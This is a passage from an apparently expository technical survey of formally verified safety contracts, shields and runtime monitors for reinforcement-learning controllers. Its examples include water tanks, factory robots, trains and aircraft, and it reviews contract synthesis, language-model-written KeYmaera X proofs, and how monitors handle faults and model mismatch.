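The factory robot was simulated in Simulink and the highway car in highway-env. The systems in the other studies that combine dL contracts with learning agents also ran only in simulation: Fulton and Platzer's cruise control, Qian and Mitsch's vehicle, and the car, aircraft and airship of Teuber and colleagues. VeriPhy's verified monitors ran on robot hardware in 2018, but that work did not test a trained network under a contract.

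In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for a Robot Being Pursued* (2022), an agent learns to drive a robot to a target while a second robot chases it. The first robot is captured if the two come within 20 centimetres of each other, and it must also stay 20 centimetres away from an obstacle. Control barrier functions correct the agent's actions when necessary, both during and after training. All training episodes were safe, and tests in simulation and on real robots followed. The correction works like a shield, so it enforces the safety condition on hardware, although in a small laboratory setting.

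Robots with learned policies are meanwhile moving into factories without such conditions. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) transfers policies for teams of robots from simulation to real machines and discourages collisions through the reward. A robot loses a large number of points when a collision begins and a smaller number for every time step it lasts. If these penalties were 10 points and 1 point, a robot would lose 15 points for one collision of five steps and 55 for five collisions of one step each. With a flat penalty of 3 points per step, it would lose 15 in either case. The paper's reward therefore discourages new collisions more strongly, but no finite penalty can rule them out.

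A contract might be feasible for these robots because they choose their velocity directly and carry two laser scanners (LiDAR), which measure the distance to nearby objects. The simple contract above needs little else except the top speed of the other machines, which the fleet operator knows. The agent receives a thinned-out version of the scan, in which a narrow object could disappear, so a monitor should use the original measurements.

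Industry also uses learning to attack controllers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), a mobile robot delivers parts on a shop floor where people work. Its controller, which is not learned, predicts the motion of the robot and nearby people and plans accordingly, with laser scanners as a backup. The learning agent controls a simulated worker who walks at up to 1.5 m/s and tries to cause a collision. In effect, the agent searches for the worst-case reaction that a contract would require an engineer to derive. Any collision it finds shows a fault in the controller, but a collision may still be possible if it finds none.

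That test excludes collisions in which a person walks into a stationary robot or runs into a moving robot from behind, because neither would be the robot's fault. The first case matches the option v = 0 in the factory contract. The definitions of safety for the two factory robots differ on the second case, because the simple contract counts an opponent that approaches from behind. A robot that satisfies the rule in the shop-floor test could therefore still violate the contract.

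Evidence from other industries is also limited to models. Spacecraft docking is a benchmark task in the ARCH competition, and no tool has solved it in full. The University of Münster group works on Simulink models of a temperature control system and an infusion pump, and the pump has no learning agent. The voltage converter and oil pump that Brorholt and colleagues study are also simulations. Proofs exist for train and aircraft control protocols that operators use or plan to use, but the trained collision-avoidance networks were tested only in simulated encounters. Manganaris and colleagues observe that learned robots are becoming viable as household assistants, vehicle controllers and medical assistants, so such robots may well come into use before their safety has been proved.

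The table compares these systems. "Enforced" means that a monitor, shield or filter corrects the agent, and "proved" refers to the trained network itself.

| System | Work | Property | Time horizon | Enforced or proved | Simulation or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Adelt and colleagues | Keeps its distance or stands still | Unlimited | Enforced | Simulink model |
| Highway car | Prebet and colleagues | No collision with one other car in the lane | Unlimited | Enforced; proof failed for both networks | Simulation |
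| Cruise control | Fulton and Platzer | No collision | Unlimited | Enforced | Simulation |
| Cruise control | Teuber and colleagues | No collision | Unlimited | Proved after retraining, except at very small gaps | Simulation |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Teuber and colleagues | No near-collision with an intruder in level flight | Encounters 6 to 40 s ahead | Proved for two of eight networks | Simulation |
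| Airship | Teuber and colleagues | No collision with obstacles in turbulent wind | Unlimited | Proof failed | Simulation |
| Water distribution and temperature control | University of Münster | Level or temperature stays within limits | Unlimited | Contract proved sufficient, to be enforced | Simulink models |
| Voltage converter and oil pump | Brorholt and colleagues | No unsafe state at decision times | Tested per episode | Enforced, with statistical evidence only | Simulation |
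| Vehicle with speed limits | Qian and Mitsch | Obeys speed limits | No guarantee | Neither; monitor used in the reward | Simulation |
| Quadrotor | Sasaki and colleagues | Meets its flight specification | 5 s | Proved together with the plant, without a contract | Computer model |
| Pursued robot | *Safe Reinforcement Learning for a Robot Being Pursued* | Avoids capture and obstacles | Tested per episode | Enforced by barrier functions | Simulation and real robots |
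| Team of factory robots | *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* | Few collisions | No guarantee | Neither; penalties in the reward | Simulation and real robots |

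## Can contracts be produced without a verification expert?

In 2024, the Münster group used KeYmaera X to prove ten resilience properties of its water distribution system and factory robot. Resilience is a system's ability to cope with disruptions. The two hardest proofs took 169 and 259 manual steps, or roughly two and three person-days, and the other eight took less than a day each.

Step counts are only a rough measure of effort. Both of the hardest proofs advanced by about 85 steps a day, but a well-chosen invariant can make a proof much shorter and still take a day to find. Counts from different studies may also refer to different things. KeYmaera X runs through the 21,000 steps of the highway proof in 15 seconds, and nobody entered them one by one. Person-days are more informative, but these cover only the proofs, not the work of bounding the worst-case reaction and writing the contract.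 The people who did the proofs had also developed the method, while an engineer new to dL would have to learn it first.

### Contracts from restricted English

The English templates by Adelt and colleagues extend the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), a program that turns requirements in restricted English into logical formulas. An engineer fills in the gaps of a fixed sentence. For the tank, such a sentence might be:

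> At every decision, the agent shall choose the *supply limit* so that the *water level* stays at or above the *minimum* for the next *ten seconds*, even if *demand equals the supply limit*.

This is an illustration, not one of the published templates. The words in italics give the action s, the variable h, the threshold h_min, the sample time T and the worst-case reaction. Together with the equation h′ = i − d, they determine the contract h + T(i − s) ≥ h_min. FRET helps derive both the safety property of the whole system and the agent's contract from sentences in this style.

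Writing requirements from templates removes one source of mistakes, ambiguous wording. "The tank must hold a metre of water every ten seconds" could refer only to the moments when the agent makes a decision, or to the whole time between them. A template has one meaning, chosen by someone who knew that a contract has to cover the whole time.

The engineer still has to know the worst case. If the last entry were "demand equals half the supply limit", the sentence would still be grammatical, but the contract would be too loose. Templates also don't help with problems nobody has written a template for, and they produce formulas but not proofs. Adelt and colleagues derived the necessary properties and contracts for several case studies, so the templates can express what these systems need. Testing whether they can replace expertise would require giving them to engineers who don't know dL and checking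 the contracts they write.

### Computing an envelope as a game

Engineers usually know which actions a machine has and what must never happen, but find it much harder to work out when each action is safe. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, present an algorithm that fills in these conditions. Its input is a model with blanks, such as this one of a train that must stop before a point e:

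```
A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ (blank 1)  →
   [( ((?blank 2; a := A) ∪ (?blank 3; a := −B)); plant )*]  e − p > 0
```

The train has position p, speed v, acceleration A and braking deceleration B. Blank 1 is for the states from which the train can be kept safe, and the other two are for the conditions under which it may accelerate or brake. A solution must make the formula true and permit at least one action in every state that blank 1 covers. The second requirement rules out envelopes that, like the contract for the tank with the hospital, leave the agent without a permitted action.

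CESAR treats control as a game between two players. One chooses whether a train accelerates or brakes, and the other tries to cause an accident by choosing when, within T seconds, the first player gets its next turn. The train can be kept safe for ever from exactly those states where the first player has a winning strategy. CESAR permits an action if it keeps the train in these states until the next decision. Kabra and colleagues prove that this solution is the most permissive possible, meaning that no other covers more states and none that covers the same states allows more actions.

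A controller can't solve a game before every decision, so CESAR looks for an equivalent formula in plain arithmetic. To get one, it takes options away from the first player. A player who can win with fewer options can also win with all of them, so the result is safe, though it may be too strict. For the train, CESAR leaves only braking. Braking again and again has the same effect as braking once and never stopping, which removes the loop. The equation of motion then has an explicit solution, and blank 1 becomes

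e − p > v²/(2B)

This is the stopping distance, which a person had to think of in the earlier examples. Blank 3 is simply "true". For blank 2, CESAR computes when the train would still have its stopping distance after accelerating for T seconds:

e − p > v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B)

At 20 m/s, with B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 2 s, the train needs more than 200 metres to stop and more than 261.5 metres to be allowed to accelerate.

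The same steps can be done by hand for a tank with two actions, closing the supply or setting the limit to 0.07 m/s, and a town that always draws the full limit. Keeping the supply closed for ever is safe from any level of at least 1 m. With an inflow of 0.02 m/s, the agent may open the supply if h + 10·(0.02 − 0.07) ≥ 1, so the level h must be at least 1.5 m, as in the original contract. But CESAR's models have a finite list of actions, so an agent that picks any limit from a continuous range doesn't fit them directly.

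Repeating one action forever isn't always enough. In another example, a robot moves along a corridor at constant speed V and has to turn into a side passage of width 2R before it reaches a dead end. When the first player may switch actions once, CESAR computes that the robot is safe in the corridor if V·T < 2R. A faster robot could pass the whole opening between two decisions. Allowing a second switch adds no further states.

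CESAR checks whether a solution is the most permissive possible by trying to prove that the second player can force an accident from every state the solution leaves out. This works for the train because braking is always at least as safe as accelerating, so if braking can't prevent an accident, nothing can. If the proof attempt fails, the envelope is still safe, but CESAR can guarantee at most that it is the best among strategies with a limited number of switches. This restriction matters for a car that has to circle a race track at constant speed, because the car must keep steering for ever and no limited number of switches is enough.

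CESAR is guaranteed to finish with a solution of at least this quality if the differential equations have explicit solutions and the arithmetic solver is complete. For other equations, it relies on automatically generated invariants and may return a stricter envelope. The arithmetic is the main obstacle to larger models. One benchmark timed out after 20 minutes, but it finished in 26 seconds once Kabra and colleagues simplified the formulas between steps.

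### Computing contracts from other contracts

An engineer may already have contracts for the rest of a system and need one for a missing component. Narter and colleagues compute it with an operation called the quotient, which returns the least demanding contract that still ensures the whole system meets its target. Their example is an emergency-braking system with one-second steps. In each step, the vehicle may travel at most the distance to the obstacle minus 1 metre, and it follows its speed command to within 0.5 m/s. If the obstacle is 5 metres away, the system meets its target as long as the missing supervisor commands at most 3.5 m/s. A learning agent could serve as the supervisor.

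Their contracts use a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1), which can also require things to happen repeatedly, such as the vehicle moving. The exact quotient may not be expressible in GR(1), in which case the algorithm returns an approximation that is safe to use but may demand more than necessary. GR(1) also describes behaviour as a sequence of steps, so the numerical values must account for what happens between steps, as the vehicle's distance does here. A GR(1) contract does not replace a dL proof about continuous motion.

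*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which an agent fails to learn because its task description is too coarse. The paper's program, AutoSpec, works on tasks of the form "reach this region while staying in that one". It trains an agent, finds where it fails, and narrows the regions or adds intermediate goals and alternative routes. Every run that satisfies the new description also satisfies the old one.

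One of AutoSpec's procedures removes from the permitted region the last few states before each recorded failure, together with everything between them. For a car that must not pass a point m, this would remove some states in which the car hasn't passed m but can no longer stop in time. The result approaches the condition that CESAR derives, but it is based on simulated accidents and only covers the places where they occurred. AutoSpec aims to raise the probability of success above a chosen threshold and does not prove safety. Its states may be continuous, but time is again discrete.

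### What provers can do alone

The ARCH competition has a category for theorem provers as well as the one for neural-network controllers. Mitsch, Patel and colleagues (2025) and Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the results of its two latest rounds, both under the subtitle *Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*. KeYmaera X attempted the problems in three modes. In the automatic mode it received only the model and the claim, in the second it received hints such as invariants, and in the third it received a complete proof script. The table shows how many problems it proved in 2025 and 2026.

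| Problems | Number | Automatic | With hints | Scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models of many kinds | 61 | 50, then 50 | 52, then 49 | 60, then 60 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 59, then 85 | 96, then 56 | 107, then 101 |
| Games | 3 | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 | 3, then 3 |
| Case studies (trains, aircraft, robots) | 8 | 5, then 5 | 6, then 5 | 8, then 8 |

The clearest progress is in automatic proofs about nonlinear equations, where the share of problems solved rose from 42 to 60 per cent. The figures in the hints column fell because KeYmaera X no longer switches to full automation when a user's hints fail, as it did in 2025. A change to its command-line interface removed this fallback.

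The last row matters most for contracts because its models combine control decisions with motion. It shows no progress in the automatic mode, and Mitsch, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements haven't yet helped there. The three case studies that still need a script involve harder arithmetic. The row covers only eight problems, so it is a weak basis for predictions.

People usually write the invariants and a tool does the proofs, as with a water tank model from the Simulink documentation, which has no learning agent. The tank's valve has an open state and two closing states, and no single invariant for the flow covers all three. People therefore split the model into three cases and wrote invariants for each. While the tank fills at 10 units per second, for example, the level is at most 1,090 + 10t, where t is the time since the last step. The tool, HHLPy, then generated more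 than 690 proof obligations and proved all of them automatically, which showed that the level stays between 190 and 1,100.

### Language models that write proofs

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to write proofs for KeYmaera X. GPT-5 describes the problem in words, then proposes a proof script. KeYmaera X runs the script and returns its output, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong, and the loop starts again. The five test problems were a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a coolant system for a nuclear power plant, an oscillator, and a population of predators and prey.

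KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of the five problems. GPT-5 solved all five when it received summaries of earlier attempts, but only two when it received the full list of attempts instead. Each problem was given two sets of four parallel runs, with a budget of $12 per set. Nine of the ten sets found a proof, costing $2 to $7 and taking 17 to 47 minutes. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant system, though this figure is anecdotal.

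The population problem shows what kind of insight was necessary. A forest department has to keep the numbers of prey, x, and predators, y, above given minimums. It can release more animals from time to time, but doesn't know how long it will have to wait until the next opportunity. The populations follow

x′ = a·x − b·x·y and y′ = d·x·y − g·y

where a, b, d and g are positive constants. Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b, so populations that start there stay there, however long the wait. If this point is at 50 prey and 10 predators and the forest has 40 and 7, the department should release 10 and 3. The strategy works as long as both populations start at or below this balance and the balance is above the minimums. GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line script with the right invariant and a proof rule that people seldom use.

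Because KeYmaera X checks every step, these results are easier to trust than most claims about language models. But they come from only five problems, which Kabra and colleagues designed and which include no learning agents. For these proofs, GPT-5 also received complete models that included every assumption the claim needs.

In a second experiment, some of these assumptions were missing, and GPT-5 had to find them together with the conditions for each action. A solver or KeYmaera X checked each guess. GPT-5 solved four of the five problems for $0.70 to $5.50 each, but used up its $10 budget on the fifth, the coolant system, without solving it. An earlier synthesis tool for hybrid games, which doesn't use a language model, solved none of the five.

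Results for ordinary programs, which have no differential equations, are not obviously better. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), GPT-4o succeeded on 49 per cent of the problems and Mistral-large on 31 per cent, with 50 candidate invariants for each. Both models are older than GPT-5, which probably also benefited from KeYmaera X's feedback. Counting correct invariants can also be misleading because, as *Quokka* (2025) points out, any condition that is always true qualifies, but only a strong one helps with a proof. In the tank, for instance, i ≥ 0 is an invariant because the program never changes i, but it doesn't limit how far the water can fall.

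### Is it the right contract?

KeYmaera X can check whether a proof establishes a formula, but not whether the formula expresses what the town wants, because the formula is the only statement of the town's wishes it has been given. Kabra and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed the planning step from their synthesis experiment. GPT-5 then produced verified solutions for three problems, but one of them wasn't the solution the user had described. Its proof was still correct, because it only had to show that the solution never loses the game and never gets stuck.

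Synthesis can also return a correct but useless condition, so somebody has to read the assumptions the program adds. If the hospital always draws more than flows into the tank, for example, the correct condition on starting states is "false", which means that no starting state is permitted and the completed safety claim is vacuous.

Synthesis still leaves people with less to validate. For the train, they have to confirm the equations of motion, the list of actions and the requirement e − p > 0, which is easy to understand. The condition for accelerating, which is far easier to get wrong, follows from these. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* sketches a framework based on the same separation. An engineer states what must never happen and leaves blanks in the controller model. Either envelope synthesis or an analysis of the trained network fills them in. A condition taken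 from the network describes what the network does, which may be wrong, so a theorem prover checks the completed model against the engineer's requirement.

A proof expert may therefore become less necessary than someone who knows the plant. This person doesn't need to follow a 49-line script but must judge whether the assumptions are realistic and the requirement is complete. That step is easy to skip if a language model writes both the contract and the proof, and KeYmaera X will not detect the omission.

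Two people could write the requirement independently and have KeYmaera X test whether their formulas are equivalent, as it did for the two versions of the highway monitor. A difference would reveal a mistake, but agreement wouldn't rule one out, since both people may have misunderstood the town in the same way. Asking the operator concrete questions takes less work. For the original tank, an engineer could ask whether the agent may close the supply for an hour. An operator who remembers the hospital will say no, even though the contract allows it and the safety proof is correct.

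## What happens when the real system departs from the model?

The tank's safety proof assumes that the pump works, the agent decides on time and the gauge is right. Suppose the level is 1.5 m, the inflow is 0.02 m/s, and the agent sets a limit of 0.06 m/s, which is fairly cautious because the contract permits 0.07 m/s. In the model, the level ten seconds later is at least 1.1 m, which leaves a margin of 10 cm. The table shows what happens to that margin if the town draws the full limit and one of these assumptions fails.

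| Fault | Level at the next decision |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 m |
| The gauge reads 0.1 m too high | 1.0 m |
| A leak loses 0.01 m/s | 1.0 m |
| The pump fails right after the decision | 0.9 m |
| The next decision comes five seconds late | 0.9 m |
| Wrong gauge, failed pump and late decision together | 0.5 m |

The three faults in the last row lower the water level by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 m on their own, but by 0.6 m together, because the late decision adds five seconds without inflow. In every row, the agent set a limit that its contract permits. The proof in KeYmaera X is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this tank.

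An engineer could build all three faults into the worst-case reaction. With the pump off, the decision five seconds late and the true level at 1.4 m, the contract becomes 1.4 − 15·s ≥ 1.0, so the largest permitted limit is about 0.027 m/s. The town would then lose more than 60 per cent of its permitted peak supply, even on days when everything works.

### Stressors and service levels

Adelt, Mensing and Herber (2024), in *Reusable Specification Patterns for Verification of Resilience in Autonomous Hybrid Systems*, avoid paying this price all the time by letting the contract respond to the amount of stress. They call a fault or disturbance a stressor and provide dL patterns for four types. Discrete noise adds a bounded error to a value, such as a sensor reading. Continuous noise adds a bounded term to a differential equation, which can represent a leaking tank or a drifting robot. A delay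 lets the agent's clock run past T by a bounded amount. A failure is a free choice between a program and its broken version, which for the tank's pump could be

```
pump  =  (i := 0.02) ∪ (i := 0)
```

Inside the loop, the pump may fail and recover any number of times. Each pattern only adds behaviour to the model, which still includes the case where the noise is zero and the pump never fails. A proof for the disturbed system therefore also covers the undisturbed one. The patterns don't need failure rates, which engineers often don't have.

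The main example is the Münster group's water distribution system. Its agent chooses the inflow, up to a fixed maximum, as well as the supply limit. In earlier work on a similar system, the group trained an agent to supply the town on a limited energy budget by switching off pumps when demand was low. The 2024 version has three service levels: full, degraded and none. Each level has a range of permitted actions and a pair of thresholds for the water level, and an action must satisfy both:

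worst_low(x, a) ≥ θ_low  ∧  worst_high(x, a) ≥ θ_high

Here worst_low is the lowest level that can occur before the next decision if the pump works, and worst_high is the lowest level if it fails. Both conditions follow the threshold pattern. The high-stress threshold for full service equals the low-stress threshold for degraded service, so a pump failure during full service leaves enough water to continue with degraded service.

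For the simple tank with an inflow of 0.02 m/s, one could define the levels as follows, each with a single supply limit to keep the arithmetic short.

| Service | Supply limit | Level kept if the pump works | Level kept if the pump fails | Permitted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.02 m/s | 1.3 m | 1.1 m | 1.3 m |
| Degraded | 0.01 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.0 m | 1.1 m |
| None | 0 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |

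At each decision, the program checks the service levels from the top down. If any actions satisfy the contract for full service, the agent must pick one of them. It may move to degraded service only if no action satisfies that contract, and to no service only if no action satisfies the contract for degraded service either. The agent therefore can't satisfy its contract by keeping the supply closed forever, which the plain threshold contract allowed.

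Suppose the pump fails just after the first decision and works again from the fourth, and the town always draws the limit.

| Time | Pump | Level | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Fails | 1.3 m | Full |
| 10 s | Off | 1.1 m | Degraded |
| 20 s | Off | 1.0 m | None |
| 30 s | Works again | 1.0 m | None |
| 40 s | On | 1.2 m | Degraded |
| 50 s | On | 1.3 m | Full |

The two thresholds ensure that service degrades step by step and that the level never falls below the minimum, but they do not ensure recovery, because an agent choosing from a range of limits might keep the level where it is. Adelt and colleagues therefore also require the minimum rise per decision described earlier, which applies under low stress until full service returns. In the table, the level rises by at least 0.1 m per decision once the pump works, so getting from 1.0 to 1.3 m takes at most three decisions.

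A property such as "the pump has been off for less than a minute" refers to the past, but a dL formula describes the state at the end of a run. The model therefore needs observers, which are extra variables that record when a failure began, how high the water was and which limit was in force. These variables never affect the rest of the system.

Adelt and colleagues proved four properties of the water distribution system:

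- If the pump fails during full service and has been off for less than a given time, the system still provides degraded service.
- Once the pump has worked for a given time, the system provides at least degraded service.
- Once it has worked for a given longer time, the system provides full service.
- The level never falls below the minimum, whatever the pump does.

The two properties about recovery were the hardest to prove.

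The other six properties concern the factory robot under delays, sensor noise and drift. At full service the robot moves and keeps an evasion distance, which leaves its opponents room to avoid it. Under high stress it keeps only the shorter distance it needs to stop, and if it can't keep that either, it stands still. As with the tank, the contract accounts for the stressors through the worst-case reaction. In the earlier calculation, such a robot was allowed to drive at 2 m/s with a sample time of half a second and an opponent 2 metres away. If its decision may come a quarter of a second late, the permitted speed falls to 1 m/s.

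Recovery could not be proved for the robot, because an opponent can block it for ever even when there is no stress. The water level must rise when the pump works and the agent restricts the supply, but the robot's distance to an opponent depends on where the opponent drives, and the model lets the opponent drive anywhere within its speed limit. A recovery proof would need a further assumption, for example that every opponent eventually moves away.

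Each of the ten properties concerns one type of stressor. For the water distribution system, the proofs cover only pump failures, although Adelt and colleagues also work out the worst-case reactions for leaks and delays. The combined faults in the first table show that separate proofs for each fault would not be enough. The bounds also matter, because if a leak loses more water than the pump delivers, the level keeps falling even with the supply closed, and no service level can prevent this.

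### Learning an unknown number while running

Sometimes engineers know that the tank leaks but not how large the leak is. They could always assume the largest plausible leak, but measurements taken while the tank runs might show that most of this caution is unnecessary. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that become more permissive as such measurements come in.

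For a tank with an unknown constant leak, the contract could be

h + T·(i − s − L) ≥ h_min

where L is an upper bound on the leak. The proof treats L as a symbol and assumes only that the true leak is no larger and that the inflow is at least L, so that closing the supply is always safe. The program can therefore lower L at any time without a new proof. Feng and colleagues also require the invariant to be monotone, which means that a tighter bound never turns a state that counted as safe into one that doesn't.

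The program has to obtain L from noisy measurements. Suppose each measurement equals the true leak plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements has an error with standard deviation σ/√n, so with probability at least 1 − ε the leak is at most

L = average + z·σ/√n

where z depends on the tolerated failure probability ε. For a probability of one in a million, z is about 4.75. Suppose the engineer starts with L = 0.02 m/s, σ is 0.002, and the measurements average 0.004. At a level of 1.5 m, the largest permitted limit is 0.05 m/s before any measurement, about 0.0565 after one and 0.064 after 25. If the engineer knew the leak exactly, it would be 0.066.

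Feng and colleagues apply this to trains, among other things. In one example, the unknown is the slope of the track, which varies with the position x. They assume that its effect on the train's acceleration changes by at most k per metre. A measurement ωᵢ taken at position xᵢ then says something about other positions, but less and less with distance. Combining several measurements with weights λᵢ that add up to 1 gives the upper bound

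Σ λᵢ·(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + z·σ·√(Σ λᵢ²)

The first part is smallest when the nearest measurements get most of the weight, and the second is smallest when all measurements count equally. Using a few recent measurements works better on an irregular track with a good sensor, and averaging many works better on a smooth track with a poor sensor. The agent can learn to choose the weights, because the bound still holds when they are chosen badly, although it is looser.

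The bound would be wrong, however, if the agent could look at the measurements before choosing the weights. Suppose it computes a separate bound from each of 20 measurements, each with a 5 per cent chance of being too low, and keeps the lowest. That bound has a 64 per cent chance of being too low. The agent therefore has to choose the weights knowing only where and when the measurements were taken. It also can't use a measurement again at a later decision, because the train's position by then may depend on that measurement's result.

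Each statistical update uses up part of a safety budget, the total failure probability that the designer accepts. A budget of one in a million allows 100 updates at one in 100 million each. Splitting the budget this way raises z from 4.75 to 5.61, so frequent updates make each bound wider. Once the budget is used up, the program stops updating its bounds, but the agent can keep running with the ones it has.

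This guarantees that a run starting in a permitted state is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the whole budget. The rest of the argument, about what is safe if the bounds are correct, remains an ordinary dL proof. Besides the usual proofs about the invariant and the available actions, an engineer has to prove that each rule for computing a bound is valid. None of these proofs involves probabilities. Of the 32 proofs the experiments required, 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help, and an experienced user of KeYmaera X could do the others in under an hour.

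The experiments compared three agents on simulated tasks: one with no shield, one with the adaptive shield, and one with a shield that never updated its initial bounds. The third agent still received the improved estimates as information, so any advantage the adaptive agent has over it comes from the looser shield. The table gives averages over three training runs, with crashes counted separately during training and during 10,000 test steps.

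| Task | Reward: no shield | Reward: adaptive | Reward: fixed | Crashes without a shield (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 / 1.3 |
| Train on irregular tracks, good sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 / 0 |
| Train on smoother tracks, poor sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 / 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 / 0.7 |
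| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 / 25 |

Neither shielded agent crashed. In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield recovered almost all of the reward lost with the fixed shield, but for the train on one hill it recovered only about half. In the robot task, the advantage over the unshielded agent is too small to mean much with three training runs.

The robot task shows most clearly why adapting matters. The robot has to cross a river, but it doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. With a fixed shield, it can never cross, since any crossing point might be water. The adaptive agent learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In the aircraft task, the agent doesn't know whether the intruder also follows the collision-avoidance rules. If the agent can establish that it does, a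 gentler manoeuvre is enough.

The absence of crashes is weak evidence that the guarantee holds. Each aircraft episode was allowed a failure probability of at most one in ten million. If every episode in the 400,000 training steps had run its full 40 steps, there would have been 10,000 episodes with a combined failure probability of at most 0.1 per cent, so no crash would be expected. The simulators also satisfied the models' assumptions, which a real train might not. Running the shield added at most 15 per cent to the training time, so the time needed to compute the bounds is not a serious objection.

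A more serious limitation is that the program can only lower L, its bound on the leak. Suppose 25 measurements have brought L down to 0.0059 m/s, and then a pipe cracks and the leak grows to 0.02. At 1.5 m the shield still permits a limit of 0.064, under which the town could draw the tank down to 0.86 m in ten seconds. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the model assumes a constant leak. To cover it, an engineer would have to foresee that the leak can grow and specify how fast, as Feng and colleagues do for the slope of the track.

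### Comparing the motion with the model

Nobody can list every fault in advance, but a program can check whether the plant still behaves like the model. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes a ModelPlex monitor that takes the previous sample's values as the model's starting state and tests whether the model could have produced the current measurements.

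In the tank, the demand may be anything from 0 to s. If the level was h at the last sample, τ seconds ago, the new level h⁺ must therefore satisfy

h + τ·(i − s) ≤ h⁺ ≤ h + τ·i

Suppose the gauge is exact and the program reads it every second, while the agent decides every ten. With an inflow of 0.02 m/s and a limit of 0.06 m/s on the town's draw, the level may fall by up to 4 centimetres or rise by up to 2 between readings. If the pump fails and the town draws the full limit, the level drops 6 centimetres in the first second, so the monitor raises an alarm at 1.44 m, when there is still plenty of water. If the program checked the level only when the agent decides, the alarm would come at 0.9 m.

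If the pump fails while the town is drawing only 0.03 m/s, the monitor doesn't react. The level falls by 3 centimetres a second, and the model also allows this with a working pump and a demand of 0.05 m/s. Missing the failure does no harm at this point, because a level that falls no faster than the model allows can't get below 1.1 m before the next decision. The monitor only has to detect when the proof no longer covers the level, so it doesn't need to identify what is wrong with the tank.

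An inaccurate gauge makes departures from the model much harder to detect. If readings may be off by up to 0.1 m either way, a reading of 1.5 m means the true level is between 1.4 and 1.6 m. Suppose the gauge happens to be exactly right, the pump fails and the town draws 0.06 m/s. The readings then fall by 6 centimetres a second, 2 more than the model allows. But the first reading could have been 0.1 m too high and the latest 0.1 m too low, so the monitor can't rule out gauge error until the readings have fallen over 0.2 m further than the model allows. That takes ten seconds, and by then the level has dropped from 1.5 m to 0.9 m. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to inexact sensors and to actuators that don't do exactly what the controller commands. The actual effect of a command often can't be measured,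 for instance when a wheel slips, and the monitor then has to infer it from how other quantities change over time.

A monitor can also be too sensitive. In the highway study, a strict check of the motion would have switched the shield off in most states. Engineers therefore have to widen the model to include ordinary disturbances, and each widening makes the contract stricter.

### Several models at once

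*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes an agent that uses failed checks to learn which model is right. The agent starts with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. It takes only actions that all the remaining candidates permit, and it discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it.

Suppose there are three models of the tank, with leaks of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 m/s. At a level of 1.5 m, the highest permitted limits are 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05 m/s respectively, so at first the agent may choose at most 0.05. If it chooses 0.05 and the level after ten seconds is 1.3 m, any of the three models could still be correct, because each leak could produce that level with a suitable demand. If the agent instead closes the supply for ten seconds, the level rises by 20 centimetres, by 10 or not at all, depending on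 the leak. This single decision identifies the correct model, but it leaves the town without water for ten seconds.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of the algorithm that prioritises actions that help rule out wrong models, as long as those actions are safe under every candidate model. If every wrong model can be ruled out by a safe action in every state, the set of candidates shrinks to the correct model with probability 1. The candidates come from a library of model updates, which are programs that change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the differential equations and adjusts the controller to match. Another turns a fixed obstacle into a moving one, and a third builds a linear model and its controller from recorded data.

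In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed from one episode to the next. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent with several models never crashed, while an agent under Justified Speculative Control crashed 204 times and earned less reward. This is a fair test of the method, but an easy one because the correct model was among the candidates.

The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is correct. The correct model never contradicts an observation, so it stays in the set, and the agent takes only actions that this model permits. If no candidate is correct, the theorem guarantees nothing. For example, if the true leak is 0.03 m/s, the level falls to 1.4 m when the agent closes the supply, and the program removes all three models. The published algorithm permits every action that is safe according to all remaining models,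 so with no models left it permits every action, including a limit that would empty the tank.

When the program has rejected every model of the plant, none is left to restrict the agent's actions. A simple rule can prevent this by switching to the fallback controller when no models remain, but that controller's safety proof also depends on one of the rejected models.

Measurement noise can cause the same failure even when the correct model is in the set, because one bad reading may remove it. To avoid this, a monitor has to allow for the largest possible error, which also makes wrong models harder to remove. Feng and colleagues' method handles noise directly and covers infinitely many parameter values instead of a short list, but its guarantee is only probabilistic and still depends on the right model being in the family.

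### From an alarm to a safe action

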